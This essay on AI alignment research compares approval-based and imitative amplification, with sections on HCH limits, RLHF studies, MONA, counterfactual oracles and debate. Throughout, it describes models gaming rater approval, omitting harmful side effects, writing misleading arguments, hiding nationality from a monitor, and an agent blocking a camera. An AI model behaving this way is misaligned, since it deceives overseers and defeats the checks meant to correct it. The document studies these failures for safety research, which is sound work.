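The idea goes back to Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead chooses actions based on their expected outcomes. Christiano argued that judging outcomes directly would require an overseer who could in principle evaluate the entire future, while judging actions lets developers start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve the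 two together. Amplification later offered a way to make those joint improvements.

He also expected approval-directed agents to fail more gently. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves half-heartedly and someone notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and try to hide the problem. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of an agent considering whether to take apart its user's brain to learn more about what the user wants. To avoid this, a goal-directed agent needs a goal that makes it a bad idea, while an approval-directed agent only has to predict that the user would object.

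The agent's behaviour depends on how the overseer uses the rating scale. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. The agent believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. To prevent this, the ratings have to reflect how bad a collapse would be. If the overseer gives 0.995 to turning back from a sound bridge and 0 to driving onto a collapsing one, the agent turns back.

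Christiano saw that an agent that maximises ratings might find actions that the overseer rates highly only because it misunderstands them. He hoped to avoid this by making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that it would not search for such actions unless the overseer approved of the search. In its simplest form, approval-based amplification rates only the finished answer, not how M found it, so part of the original case for safety does not apply.

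### The limit of training

Suppose that every round finds the highest-rated answer to every possible question:

Mₙ₊₁(q) = the x that maximises Amp(Mₙ)("How good is x as an answer to q?")

M₀ returns noise, so M₁ gives whatever H rates most highly without help. M₂ then maximises the approval of H helped by M₁, and M₃ maximises the approval of H helped by M₂. Hubinger draws this as a tree in which humans alternate with models, with the newest model at the top and the oldest at the bottom. Each model maximises the approval of the human just below it.

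This is not HCH, since HCH contains only humans. It is also easy to confuse with the answer that HCH would approve of most, and Hubinger warns against that mistake. The three limits satisfy different equations:

- Imitation: HCH(q) = Amp(HCH)(q)
- The answer HCH would approve of most: T(q) = the x that maximises HCH("How good is x as an answer to q?")
- Approval-based amplification: M\*(q) = the x that maximises Amp(M\*)("How good is x as an answer to q?")

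T has one maximiser at the top, and the people who rate its answers get help only from other people. In M\*, the rater's assistant is also a maximiser, and so is the assistant that helped a person rate it. If H asks whether a proof relies on a false lemma, the reply in T is what a person would say after consulting others, while the reply in M\* is whatever would earn the most approval.

An argument like the earlier one for imitation shows when the sequence settles. A question has depth 0 if H can rate every possible answer to it without asking anything. Otherwise, its depth is one greater than that of the deepest subquestion H would ask while rating any possible answer. If training always breaks ties in the same way, Mₙ stops changing on all questions of depth less than n. The condition is harder to meet than the one for imitation, because "any possible answer" includes strings that lead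 H to ask very strange questions. When the sequence does settle, its limit is a tree of maximisers whose behaviour is hard to predict. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee outer alignment for such a tree, especially since models at any level might game the approval signal. He notes an exception when the rating is defined as the distance to an answer H has already written, in which case the limit could again be HCH.

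### Would the assistant expose the flaw?

In the four-answer example, a rater with better help could still make the scheme work. The lightly assisted human gives c a 10. In the next round, H might ask a stronger assistant for the most serious flaw in each answer. If the assistant points out what is wrong with c and H is convinced, c's rating might fall to 2, and b would win with 8.

But the assistant has learned to give replies that H rates highly, so its honesty depends on what H can check. Suppose c's flaw is a misquoted figure. H looks up the figure, finds the criticism is right and gives it a 9, so training favours the true criticism. Now suppose c's flaw is an invalid step that an expert would need a week to confirm. H might give a 5 to the true criticism and a 7 to a fluent assurance that c is sound. Training then favours the assurance, c keeps its 10, and the next round repeats the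 mistake. More rounds help only if true criticisms earn more approval than false assurances at every level where H relies on them.

There is some direct evidence that training can make a model a worse critic. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to judge answers by writing critiques, and rewarding it for matching critiques written by people. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell. When the measure also counted precision, long training runs led the model to repeat the same critique. The researchers then told the system that compared critiques to check for repetition. The reward was similarity to human critiques, not a rating from an assisted human, and anyone reading the output would have noticed both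 problems. Still, the result shows that a model doesn't automatically become a better critic as its reward rises.

### The case for approval

Approval-based amplification can produce answers that people would never write. Perfect imitation gives answer a, with a true quality of 6, while a sufficiently well-informed rater would choose answer b, with a true quality of 9. Hubinger bases this advantage on the common view that judging is easier than producing, so approval should outperform imitation if people are much better at recognising good ideas than at coming up with them. The same view suggests that a human rating contains more information than an automatic measure of distance, so models could learn from fewer examples. Hubinger is less sure of this point, since a powerful language model might compute an equally informative distance.

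Approval also remains useful when M can't copy its overseer. The block-stacking robot learned to drop every pile because it was imitating a teacher who stacked faster than it could. Suppose H instead gives 0 to a collapsed pile, 7 to a slow success and 10 to a fast one. The robot can't reach 10, but it scores higher by stacking slowly than by failing, so it learns to stack. Similarly, a model that can't reproduce an amplified mathematician's full proof could get credit for correctly proving a special case.

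This advantage depends on H recognising the partial success. A model that can't write a valid proof might find it easier to write an invalid one that looks right. The capacity gap can produce useless behaviour under imitation, but under approval it can push a weak model that can't do the task well towards persuading H.

Besides Christiano's worry about the capacity gap, the email discussion that Wei Dai summarised included a practical reason for using approval. Saunders said it made experiments with people easier to run, such as Ought's reading-comprehension experiments, because of the size of the trees that tasks needed and because human experts who knew the whole tree could take part. He still preferred imitation in general, but thought some tasks might be much easier to handle with approval.

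These are reasons to think that approval is more capable or more convenient, but they don't show that it is safe. Saunders believed that approval-based amplification could also be outer aligned, and Wei Dai presumed that Christiano did too, but Wei Dai didn't understand why. Saunders said he still owed a fuller argument for why it wouldn't fail, and the correspondence as Wei Dai reported it doesn't contain one. The move away from imitation was therefore based on a clear problem with imitation and an argument for approval that Saunders had yet to give in full.

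### Gaming and concealment

Wei Dai described the most basic danger in a comment on William_S's post. Suppose some answers get high ratings only because they exploit a weakness in the overseer. If training goes on long enough, M will sample one. The update then makes M more likely to give that answer again, and each further high rating reinforces it.

Wei Dai suggested replacing maximisation with quantilisation, which picks at random from the best-rated fraction of answers. Suppose that one in a million of the initial model's answers exploits the rater. Drawing a million answers and keeping the best-rated one gives about a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one exploit, which would probably be rated best. By contrast, picking at random from the top 1 per cent of the model's answers yields an exploit at most one time in 10,000. But b, a better idea than people would produce, may also be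 very rare among the initial model's answers, so a method that avoids rare answers loses much of what made approval attractive.

Saunders shared the concern and thought it could apply to imitation too. He had two hopes. One was that the overseer could spend more effort on each rating as training draws more samples, which would work if every exploit fails against a sufficiently thorough overseer. The other was that the overseer could reject many answers that are probably good to let through very few bad ones. He thought both ideas still had to be worked out.

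M may also learn to leave things out. Suppose it has found a plan with a serious side effect. H would rate the plan 6 with the side effect disclosed, 9 without it, and 0 if H caught the omission. Leaving out the side effect then earns a higher average rating if H catches the omission less than a third of the time. Imitation doesn't create this incentive, because if H would have mentioned the side effect, an answer that omits it has a higher loss regardless of how H would have rated it.

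Hubinger thinks this incentive could spread to Amp(M)'s safety inspections of M, because developers can combine the inspection and the approval into one rating. A model trained on that rating has a direct incentive to fool H, so it might hide facts during the inspection. If the inspection includes M's internal workings, training might also make them harder to interpret. On the other hand, training for approval might produce more helpful assistants, and these may help the overseer catch more problems. Which effect is stronger depends again on whether H can tell helpful information from information that only seems helpful.

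A bad answer can do more damage the longer its flaws take to show. Hubinger notes that an idea can be very compelling at first and turn out to be useless once someone tries it. If the failure shows quickly, developers will notice that the ratings are wrong. If it takes years, approval may look much better than it is until then.

### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the closest widely used method to the first round of approval-based amplification. In most versions, people rate or compare answers with little or no help. Developers then train a reward model to predict these judgments, and train a language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

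In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Thirty-five people recruited from a freelancing site had up to three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students had up to ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

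For the passage task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained for the task and one on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because their judges tended to write only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | After training |
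|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. On the passage questions, the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming tasks, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the judges' tests.

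The experiment had serious flaws, though many people took it as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage during training on the passage task, so they could not assess whether an argument was true. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage. Using GPT-4o as a checker, Chandna and colleagues estimated that this beginning was too short to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. When they reran the original set-up, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

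They then repeated the passage experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The critique is incomplete because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific experiment or the programming experiment, though they found that the training code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. They accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong those incentives are in practice. The original team replied that the missing passages were realistic, since people with little time can't check long documents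 either.

The original results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but the two studies together help in thinking about amplification. In the original passage task, neither the model nor the rater had the information needed to get the answer right, and the model became more convincing without becoming more accurate. When both had that information, much the same training made the model more accurate. Amplification is supposed to give the rater, H, this information by having M′ find and check the relevant facts. If M′ fails to do so, or if the facts are too hard for H to check even with help, H is in the same position as the rater in the original task.

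### Approving steps instead of outcomes

An agent that acts over many steps can do things that an answerer of single questions can't, such as change the test it will face later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied one-step approval to this problem. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA chooses the action that maximises

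immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate, made before seeing what happens, of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests measured their correctness but not their thoroughness. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

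In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hid the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances critically, and used the difference to decide. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the application did not affect its performance.

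In the third, an agent in a simple grid world had to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then earned reward for pushing in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

Both methods received the same rewards in the main comparisons, so the difference came from how far ahead each method optimized. The loan experiment is weaker evidence that the monitor drove the model to conceal nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already inclined not to mention it. All three settings are small and built to contain a particular trick, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems.

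The protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In another loan experiment, the researchers rated each rewritten application by how well a frozen copy of the model did when it used the application to make the decision. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the application, this time for the frozen copy to use. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems good, rather than try it and report the score. But the agent then won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players at first, and its brilliance became clear only after the game.

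MONA doesn't solve the problem of answer c. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it keeps an incentive to influence the approval of its current action. A persuasive wrong answer needs only one step. In the programming setting, the model could also cheat in one step by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. One way to combine MONA with amplification is to use amplification to strengthen the overseer, which could then allow larger steps.

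They also describe how a stronger overseer could make things worse. Suppose the person who approves the loan summaries relies on a prediction market. The traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, predict correctly that it will lead to a high score, and bid up the price without explaining why. The overseer would then approve the summary and unknowingly reward the trick. An assistant inside Amp(M) could do the same if H asks it only how well a step will score. H would also need to ask why, and would need an assistant that had been rewarded in training for explaining.

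## Cases on the border between imitation and approval

Researchers have used three criteria to distinguish imitative amplification from approval-based amplification. Hubinger originally classified procedures by their optimum, calling a procedure imitative if it aims at HCH. He later said the defining difference is what evaluates M's answer, which is a distance measure in imitation and a human in approval. Others classify by algorithm, associating imitation with supervised learning and approval with reinforcement learning. The criteria agree on the simplest schemes but conflict on many others, so a safety argument based on one criterion may not apply to a scheme that meets only another.

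### Saunders's equivalence claim

Saunders, writing as William_S, claimed in 2019 that the two kinds of amplification can perform the same tasks in much the same way if computation is unlimited. He compared two ways to update M on a question q. As before, R(q, x) is H's rating of answer x, made with help from a frozen assistant.

His imitation update takes M's answer as the best so far, samples other possible answers, and has the assisted human rate each one. It keeps the highest-rated answer, x\*, and changes M's parameters in the direction ∇p(x\*), which makes M more likely to give x\*. His reinforcement learning update is REINFORCE without the baseline, in the direction R(q, x) × ∇log p(x).

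Given perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both updates lead to the x that maximises R(q, x). In the four-answer example, with the lightly assisted human as the rater, the imitation update might start with a (6), replace it with b (8) and then with c (10), and train M to give c. REINFORCE also ends at c. But Saunders expected the two updates to differ in practice. The imitation update could learn faster from good human examples, since M wouldn't have to find good answers by exploring, while REINFORCE could do better when the examples are poor or hard to copy exactly.

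Wei Dai didn't see why an imitator would look for the highest-rated answer. If the assisted human searches only a little, perhaps for safety reasons, then M should reproduce the result of that limited search. Shah agreed that neither update sounded like imitation. He called the first one a mixture of random search and gradients, and noted that it becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm if we replace H's rating with any other reward. He said developers could train M to imitate by collecting the assisted human's answers to many questions and training M on them.

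A short calculation supports Shah. Averaged over the answers M might give, the REINFORCE update is

Σ p(x) R(q, x) ∇log p(x) = Σ R(q, x) ∇p(x)

If the reward is 1 for x\* and 0 for everything else, only ∇p(x\*) remains, which is Saunders's imitation update. If the reward is 1 for matching what H wrote and 0 otherwise, REINFORCE pushes M towards H's answer, just as supervised copying does. So the algorithm criterion is little help in separating imitation from approval, and the distinction depends instead on where the target comes from.

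Saunders replied that he had in mind an imitated human who may do anything, including search through all possible answers for the one with the highest rating. Suppose H handles every question this way. Then

HCH(q) = the x that maximises Amp(HCH)("How good is x as an answer to q?")

This is the equation for the limit of approval-based amplification, with HCH in place of M\*. A perfect imitator of this H is therefore also a perfect approval maximiser, so the optimum criterion can't separate the two schemes until someone specifies how H works. One remaining difference is that developers can tell H not to search, whereas in Saunders's imitation update the training code searches regardless of H's instructions. Hubinger counts both updates as approval-based. Saunders later explained that he meant that imitation belongs in the same class unless developers restrict what H does, and he expected Hubinger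 to agree.

### Rating how close the model came

A human rating can also measure imitation. Suppose H first answers q with help from M′, then reads M's answer and rates it based only on how close it is to what H wrote. M then earns the top rating only by giving H's answer. Perfect training makes Mₙ₊₁ equal to Amp(Mₙ), and the limit is HCH, even though a human evaluates every answer and M learns by reinforcement learning.

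Hubinger grants that this could work in principle but is sceptical, because H still sees M's answer, and reading it could change how H thinks about the rating. Suppose H has written answer a and rates closeness from 0 to 10. M outputs answer c with a note that c makes the same point as a but corrects a slip in the second step. If H believes this and gives c a 10, c ties with a, which is enough to fail the test for outer alignment at optimum.

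Having H write the answer first still helps, because M can't influence what H has already written. Developers could add a second person to compare the two texts without trying to answer q, or use a program to compare them. If the program gives a distance of zero only when the texts match, the scheme becomes ordinary imitative amplification.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation

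Christiano doubts that supervised copying is a good way to imitate long answers. A model that copies H one word at a time has to predict each word from the words before it, which he thinks may be harder than producing a whole answer. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) points out that small mistakes also cause further mistakes, because each one takes the model further from the situations in its training data.

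Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of behaviour and infers a cost function that would explain them. Developers can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model to keep that cost low. In the maximum entropy version, the probability that H gives answer x is

p(x) = exp(−c(x)) / Z

where c(x) is the cost of x and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. H usually gives low-cost answers but sometimes gives others.

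Adversarial imitation trains two models against each other. In Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an imitator writes an answer, and a distinguisher guesses whether the imitator or a human wrote it. The imitator scores by fooling the distinguisher. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which applies this idea to behaviour in general. GAIL learns from recorded examples of an expert's behaviour, without a reward signal or further contact with the expert. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, builds a reward function into the distinguisher, so developers also get an estimate of what the expert was trying to achieve.

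If H gives answer x with probability p(x) and M gives it with probability m(x), the best possible distinguisher assigns a probability of p(x)/(p(x) + m(x)) that H wrote x. Suppose H uses one wording 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, while M uses each half the time. The distinguisher then assigns a 62 per cent chance that H wrote an answer with the first wording and 29 per cent for the second, so M's answers pass as H's more often if M uses the first wording more. When M also reaches 80 and 20 per cent, the distinguisher assigns 50 per cent to both wordings and can do no better than guess.

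Finn and colleagues prove that, with a suitable form of distinguisher, adversarial training and a form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning are the same procedure. The distinguisher learns the cost function, and the imitator minimises the cost minus the entropy of its answers, which measures how varied they are. At the optimum, the imitator gives each answer as often as the expert does. If the expert's examples come from Amp(M′), perfect training in every round again leads to HCH.

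In his original post, Hubinger says that distillation by inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning is not imitative, because its optimum is no longer HCH. But in later comments he puts GAIL and AIRL on the imitation side, because both use the expert's actions rather than the expert's evaluations. Christiano says inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning is the kind of algorithm he normally means by "imitation learning". Shah agrees that it can be a way to imitate, and notes that people use the term both for the goal of matching someone's behaviour and for the method of supervised copying.

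The verdict depends on how training uses the inferred cost. Suppose H words an answer in three ways, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The costs −ln p(x) are then about 0.5, 1.2 and 2.3. A model that minimises cost minus entropy reproduces the three probabilities, while a model that minimises cost alone always uses the first wording. Always using the first wording is harmless here, but the cost function also applies to answers that H never gave. If H's answers usually cite several sources, a simple cost function might fall with every citation, and a model that minimises it could cite hundreds. Hubinger's original verdict fits training that minimises cost alone, and his later one fits methods that match the whole distribution.

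When M can't match the expert's distribution, supervised copying pushes it to cover everything the expert does, which can produce nonsense that falls between the real examples, according to Finn and colleagues. Adversarial training gives up some variety to keep each answer realistic. This wouldn't help the block-stacking robot, which can realistically reproduce only its teacher's failures.

Christiano proposed a variant that might. H always completes the task but otherwise tries to pass for M, while M tries to pass for H. H would therefore stack the blocks slowly, and M could learn to do the same. This works only where their abilities overlap. In Christiano's example, if H can move only by walking and M only by crawling, M learns no way to move. No human evaluates what M does, but as with Wei Dai's simplified demonstrations, the limit isn't the original HCH.

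### Choosing the best of many answers

In expert iteration, a model searches for a better answer than it would usually give and then learns to copy it. In an amplified version, M could write ten answers, the assisted human could choose the best, and M could then be trained on that answer by supervised learning. This is imitation by the algorithm criterion. Qin and Springenberg took the opposite view in the title of their 2025 paper, *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data Is Reinforcement Learning*, which is listed in Gwern's *‘imitation learning’ directory*.

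Repeating the procedure shows why. Suppose M gives a in 97 per cent of cases and b, c and d in 1 per cent each, and the lightly assisted human, who rates c highest, chooses from ten of M's answers. The probability that at least one of the ten is c is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If M learns to copy the chosen answers perfectly, it will then give c about 10 per cent of the time. This rises to 63 per cent after a second round and almost 100 per cent after a third. M has become an approval maximiser, even though H never wrote c and M used only supervised learning.

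A single round has a much weaker effect, because choosing the best of ten answers can make any particular answer at most ten times as common. An exploit that M produces once in a million answers would then appear at most once in 100,000. How close the scheme comes to full approval maximisation depends on both the number of rounds and the number of answers per round.

The evaluator criterion also works poorly when H asks M′ for ten answers to q, picks the best and submits it as H's own. M then trains on the same kind of data as before, but formally it is copying H, who has only read replies from an assistant. If c persuades H, M still learns to give c. In a 2019 description of imitative amplification, Hubinger let H ask M any question except q itself. This blocks the simplest version of the shortcut, though H could still reword the question.

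### Hiding the answer from the human

Hubinger's interest in the evaluator comes from a design for an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Even such a system can influence the world through people who read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle to remove the incentive to do so. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides an answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The oracle's reward is

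I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It can't earn reward by influencing readers, because whenever there are readers the reward is zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions would do best by predicting 10.5 for this company, because the profit would then match the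 prediction (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

Such self-fulfilling predictions are especially unwelcome when people ask about risks. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a useful prediction of a risk leads people to prevent it. In the paper's version of the oracle, erasures happen only in the model world that the system uses for planning, so developers don't have to hide any real answers.

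*Contest* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, and Hubinger responded by proposing to use a counterfactual oracle for amplification. If an erasure occurs, H does not see M's answer to q before it is scored. H answers q with M's help on other questions, and an automatic system, such as a language model, scores M's answer by its distance from H's. Hubinger thought this had a good chance of being outer aligned, though he said it offered no guarantee of inner alignment. GAIL and AIRL fit the analogy because H only provides examples, but the analogy fails if a human rates how close the answers are.

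Wei Dai pointed out that H still reads M's answers to the subquestions, and M might shape those answers to make H easier to predict. Christiano replied that M should be optimized to choose each answer only for that answer's own score, and that an oracle optimized for anything broader would cause problems in any case. Requiring erasures for all the subquestions as well would prevent M from influencing H this way, but as Wei Dai observed, people would then have to work through the whole tree by hand.

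Hubinger considered subtracting the average loss on other questions in the tree, so that copies of M would gain nothing by helping each other. He then noticed that this term doesn't depend on M's answer to q, so gradient descent would produce the same updates with or without it. Training may therefore find a model that tries to reduce its loss across all the questions, even if the loss doesn't reward M for manipulating H on any one of them. Christiano objected to arguing from incentives here, and wanted arguments about which models training would select.

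### Three meanings of "myopic"

Hubinger called training that fits the counterfactual-oracle analogy "myopic", but others used the word differently. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who saw no clear safety benefit in myopic training, meant training a model to maximise only its next reward. Reinforcement learning normally multiplies each further step's reward by another factor of γ, the discount factor, and in Ngo's sense γ is zero. When Shah questioned whether GAIL and AIRL were myopic, Hubinger listed three conflicting definitions:

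- Training is myopic if γ = 0.
- Training is myopic if γ = 0 and it also encourages the model, in the limit, to consider only what its choice causes. For example, the model shouldn't cooperate with its past self in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.
- Training is myopic if no human looks at the model's output to evaluate it.

One-step approval meets the γ = 0 condition but has a human evaluate the output, while GAIL and AIRL don't use γ = 0 and involve no human evaluation of what the model does. Shah thought that the condition about causes added nothing under the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning. He also objected that the no-human definition would cover most models trained by deep reinforcement learning, since a program usually calculates their rewards. Hubinger agreed with nearly all of this. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which he co-wrote, calls agents with γ = 0 "time-limited myopic",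 a clearer term. The "myopic" in MONA's name has much the same sense.

Ngo's definition can't separate imitation from approval, because he treats imitation as a case in which the approval score measures how far the model departs from its overseer. He also showed that setting γ to zero need not change what the best model does. Let A(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same best actions if the reward is

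A(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

With γ = 0.5, an approval of 8 now and a best approval of 6 at the next step give a current reward of 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5. The long-run value is then 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, which equals the original approval.

Whether a human evaluates the output can still affect the risk of manipulation. Ngo imagined a model that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest, and if the rest contains persuasive propaganda, predicting it could sway the overseer. Hubinger replied that imitation avoids this because H never judges where M's paragraph will lead. Ngo found the reply reasonable but doubted that imitation could compete with other methods.

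Shah doubted that an automatic evaluator would be safer. He saw no reason why a model would think less about long-term consequences just because a program scored it, and he didn't know how to build a program that could evaluate a manipulative action without being manipulated. Armstrong and O'Rourke make their guarantee conditional on the automatic scorer resisting manipulation. A commenter in *problems with counterfactual oracles* asks how anyone could secure such a scorer against a superintelligence.

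Defenders of the design reply that a simple distance measure would be fairly easy to secure. A program that checks for an exact match is immune to persuasion, but it gives no credit for a correct answer in different words. A language model can recognise a paraphrase, but it makes errors that M could learn to exploit, as answer d does in the four-answer example. Replacing the human with an automatic comparison therefore doesn't remove the problem of gaming, and the safest comparisons are the least useful for long answers.

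In the table below, plain imitation and one-step approval come first for reference, and H does not search unless the row says so.

| Scheme | Is the optimum HCH? | Does a human evaluate M's output? | How does M learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the assisted human's answer | Yes | No | Supervised learning |
| Maximise one-step approval | Not in general | Yes | Reinforcement learning |
| Saunders's imitation update | Only if H would run the same search | Yes | Search, then supervised learning |
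| H writes an answer, then rates closeness | Yes, if M's answer can't sway the rating | Yes | Reinforcement learning |
| GAIL or AIRL with a perfect match | Yes | No, a trained distinguisher does | Reinforcement learning |
| Infer a reward, then maximise it alone | Not in general | No | Reinforcement learning |
| Choose the best of many answers, then copy it, over many rounds | Not in general | Yes, if a human chooses | Supervised learning |

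## Debate as a training signal

Approval-based training fails when an answer has a serious flaw that H never hears about. Debate gives a second copy of the model a reason to point it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue against each other before a human judge. They came across the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

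In its simplest form, the game has five steps:

1. Two copies of M, Alice and Bob, receive a question q.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly as much as the loser loses.

If V is 1 when the judge picks Alice and −1 when the judge picks Bob, the losses are:

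L(Alice) = −(the average of V over questions q)

L(Bob) = the average of V over questions q

The two losses add up to zero, so Alice can only do better at Bob's expense. Since both are copies of one model, developers can train it by self-play, as with the strongest Go programs. Whenever one player improves, the other faces a stronger opponent. Developers might instruct the judge to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". People can't read every debate that training requires, so developers would train another model to predict human verdicts. After training, M can give its answer without a debate.

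### One path through the tree

Suppose Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bob only has to show that Bali beats Alaska.

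A complete case for Bali or Alaska would cover every consideration, every reply to it and every reply to that reply. These arguments form a tree, and the opponents in a debate choose one path through it, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers.

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how much a judge can decide from a single line of argument. In a small version, there are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her count, so she says there are four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows the first figure is right and challenges the second. Alice then says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the range from 12 to 15, then the range from 14 to 15, until Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins. After four challenges, the judge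 has checked a few sums and one number. Each doubling of the range adds one challenge, so a count up to about a million takes twenty.

Amplification would answer the same question by asking for the count in both halves, then in all four quarters, and so on until someone had checked every number. A debate over the ten-level HCH described earlier would visit only ten of its 1.1 billion people. With distillation, amplification doesn't have to run the whole tree for each new question, but training still has to produce good answers everywhere in the tree that H might look.

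Debate saves the judge work only if Bob knows which half contains the lie. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from one path only because a capable opponent would have chosen a different path if it had been worse for Alice. If Bob has to guess, the judge learns very little from the path.

Debate also works better when there are many possible subquestions. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, Bob can refute a poor choice by naming one better place. Amplification would have to compare the destinations in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on, which takes ten levels for a thousand destinations. Amplification also relies on H to think of useful subquestions, while debate leaves this to a model that may be much better at it.

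### How close debate is to approval

In one common form of approval-based amplification, M samples two answers to a question and H chooses the better one after asking M some subquestions. Christiano observed in a comment that this set-up is very similar to debate. In both, a person compares two answers with the model's help, and the model learns from the choice.

Christiano thought the most important difference was what the model tries to achieve when it answers a subquestion. In approval-based amplification, M treats each subquestion as if it were the original question and tries to give the reply that an assisted H would prefer. In debate, each reply has to help one of the two original answers win. He regarded the other differences, such as whether the judge or the debaters decide what to discuss, as incidental because H can always ask M what to ask next.

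In the earlier example, an assistant trained on approval learned to assure H that answer c was sound, because H couldn't easily check the true criticism. In a debate between b and c, the defender of b gains nothing from reassuring H about c, so it will make the strongest criticism of c that it can get H to follow. But the defender of c will still offer the assurance, and if H finds the assurance more convincing, c wins. Debate therefore makes H much more likely to hear the criticism, but H still has to recognise that it is right.

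Christiano thinks debate's main advantage is in choosing which subquestions to train on. An error deep in the tree of subquestions may survive because amplification never happens to train on that part. A debater who benefits from exposing the error has a reason to steer the discussion there. Christiano says this was his main argument for debate in 2015.

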